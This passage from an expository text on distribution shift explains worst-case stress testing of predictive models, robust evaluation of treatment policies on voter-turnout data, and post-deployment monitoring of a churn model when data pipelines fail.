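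The guarantee is narrower than that of anchor regression in one respect. The artificial populations change the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and outcome, whereas a new testing policy changes both. Yang and colleagues show that a very large penalty can recover the causal function, which would be robust to such policies, but only under further conditions. For example, if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the errors of an ordinary regression are already unrelated to its predictions, so the penalty is zero and the method returns the ordinary regression.

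The noise assumption also rules out many medical models. For a yes/no outcome, the average squared error of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.09 at p = 0.1, so even a perfect causal predictor of disease would incur a penalty.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the method recovered the causal function and stayed accurate when the researchers changed variables that the outcome influences. They also combined the penalty with DRIG, an earlier method that uses data from several real environments and penalizes a model for doing worse in the altered ones, and tested the combination on measurements of gene activity in human cells after experimenters had suppressed individual genes. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. This is evidence that the penalty helps when used with data from several real environments, but not that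 it can replace those data.

### Choosing between treatment policies

Worst-case shifts can also help people choose between courses of action. Avery and colleagues use them to study treatment policies in the *offline bandit* problem, in which an evaluator has records of past decisions and their results but can't run new experiments.

One method uses data from several places to decide which mechanisms are allowed to vary in the search. For each variable, it pools the records from two places, labels each record with its place of origin, and tests whether the variable still depends on the label after accounting for its direct causes. If the p-value is below 0.05, the mechanism is allowed to vary. Otherwise it stays fixed, unless background knowledge suggests that it could change.

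This procedure is easier to defend than guessing, but the test can miss an important change when there are few records and flag a trivial one when there are very many.

The evaluator then searches the mechanisms' ranges for each policy's worst outcome. For yes/no variables, Avery and colleagues make this search manageable by replacing the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities with three straight lines. At log-odds of −2, for example, the lines give a probability of 20% instead of the true 12%. In their tests, this approximation made the results only slightly more variable.

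Evaluating a policy requires modeling more mechanisms than choosing a policy does. If a hospital's patients become older, the average result of a policy may get worse, but the best treatment for a patient of a given age doesn't change. Someone choosing a treatment for each kind of patient therefore needs to model only the mechanisms that alter the treatments' effects.

The main real dataset came from an experiment on voter turnout in Michigan, in which researchers sent some people letters before the 2006 primary election. The letters ranged from simple encouragement to a list of the recipient's and neighbours' past voting records. Avery and colleagues measured a policy's success by turnout minus a simulated cost for the letters. They learned the ranges of the mechanisms from five cities and also used background data, but not outcomes, from five others. The tests indicated that the mechanisms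 for the outcome, household size, year of birth and voting in three earlier primaries could vary.

On both this dataset and simulated data, their worst-case estimates were closer to the benchmark than those of two methods that limit KL divergence. They were also slightly closer than those from Thams and colleagues' quadratic method, but that comparison covered only the random policy that had generated the data.

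The benchmark is imperfect, however. For simulated data, it was the lowest result among 1,000 randomly generated datasets, and for the voting data, the lowest in any observed city. Random draws can easily miss the worst combination of mechanisms, as the face study showed, so a method that correctly found a worse one would look too pessimistic.

The advantage was smaller when the goal was to choose a policy. On the voting data, the causal method did no better than the others, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. On simulated linear data, its policies were more consistent, while one competing method failed to reach a solution. The causal method's results became more variable as the researchers added more wrong arrows to the causal graph. The study therefore supports using causal ranges to estimate how badly a policy could do, but gives less reason to expect that they will produce better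 policies.

### Monitoring a model in use

After deployment, an operator can see a shift in the incoming data but often has to wait for the true outcomes. In one example by Leest and colleagues, a music streaming service waits 37 days to learn whether its model correctly predicted which customers would leave.

Suppose the records show that customers have become less active. They may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a software fault may have replaced some customers' activity with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and compared three ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of departing customers that the model finds. The table shows the average error of each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1:

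| What changed | Assume no effect | Reweight old records | Match new records to old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set activity to zero for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting assumes that the population has changed, while matching assumes that the system now records the same customers differently. Each method works well when its assumption is right but can be worse than doing nothing when that assumption is wrong. Neither works when both changes happen together.

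The proposed solution is to reproduce the two changes separately on old records with known outcomes. The operator first identifies the faults from data pipeline information, such as a log of failed database lookups. If ages are now missing for 60% of customers, the operator deletes the same share of ages from the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then reweights the old records to match the current population, using only variables that the faults haven't affected. To estimate the model's current performance, the operator runs it on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known outcomes.

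The same procedure can help the operator decide what to repair. Rerunning the test with one fault removed shows how much that repair would improve the model's performance under current conditions.

Leest and colleagues tested this on 12 public datasets and three further cases: customers leaving the streaming service, trip durations and loan defaults. The differences between populations were real, but the researchers added the faults. When values were missing in the 12 datasets, the new method's estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. Reproducing both the population change and the fault usually worked best, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1. Accounting for the population change also improved the average estimate of a repair's benefit for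 every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

A 12-week simulation of the streaming service shows that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, customer profile lookups failed for a large share of records, but fixing the lookups would have helped little, and a change in how the system classified payments did more harm. In week 12, replacing outdated activity data with current data would even have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more departing customers.

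The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled from the week before. The researchers don't know the cause. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same recorded characteristics behave as they did before, so it can't reproduce a change in why similar customers leave. The main experiments assumed that the operator had correctly identified every fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as the operator identified fewer faults.

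*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the source of a shift with a causal graph of the whole system, from customers' behaviour to the software and the decisions based on its predictions. If recorded activity falls, for example, the operator would check whether the mix of customers has changed and whether similar customers have become less active. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unclear how well this would work in a large system.

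Reproducing an observed shift avoids one of the hardest parts of a stress test, which is deciding what changes are plausible. But the result describes only the model's current performance, and the operator can reproduce only changes that are visible in the available data. A stress test instead uses records with known outcomes to search for changes that haven't happened yet.

In the toy hospital, the worst shift of length 1 leaves the total number of tests unchanged, so an operator who monitored only that number would miss it. Someone who had found this shift before deployment would know to monitor the test results as well. The share of tested patients who are sick falls from 73% to 57%, so a drop in positive results could reveal the problem before the untested patients' diagnoses arrive.
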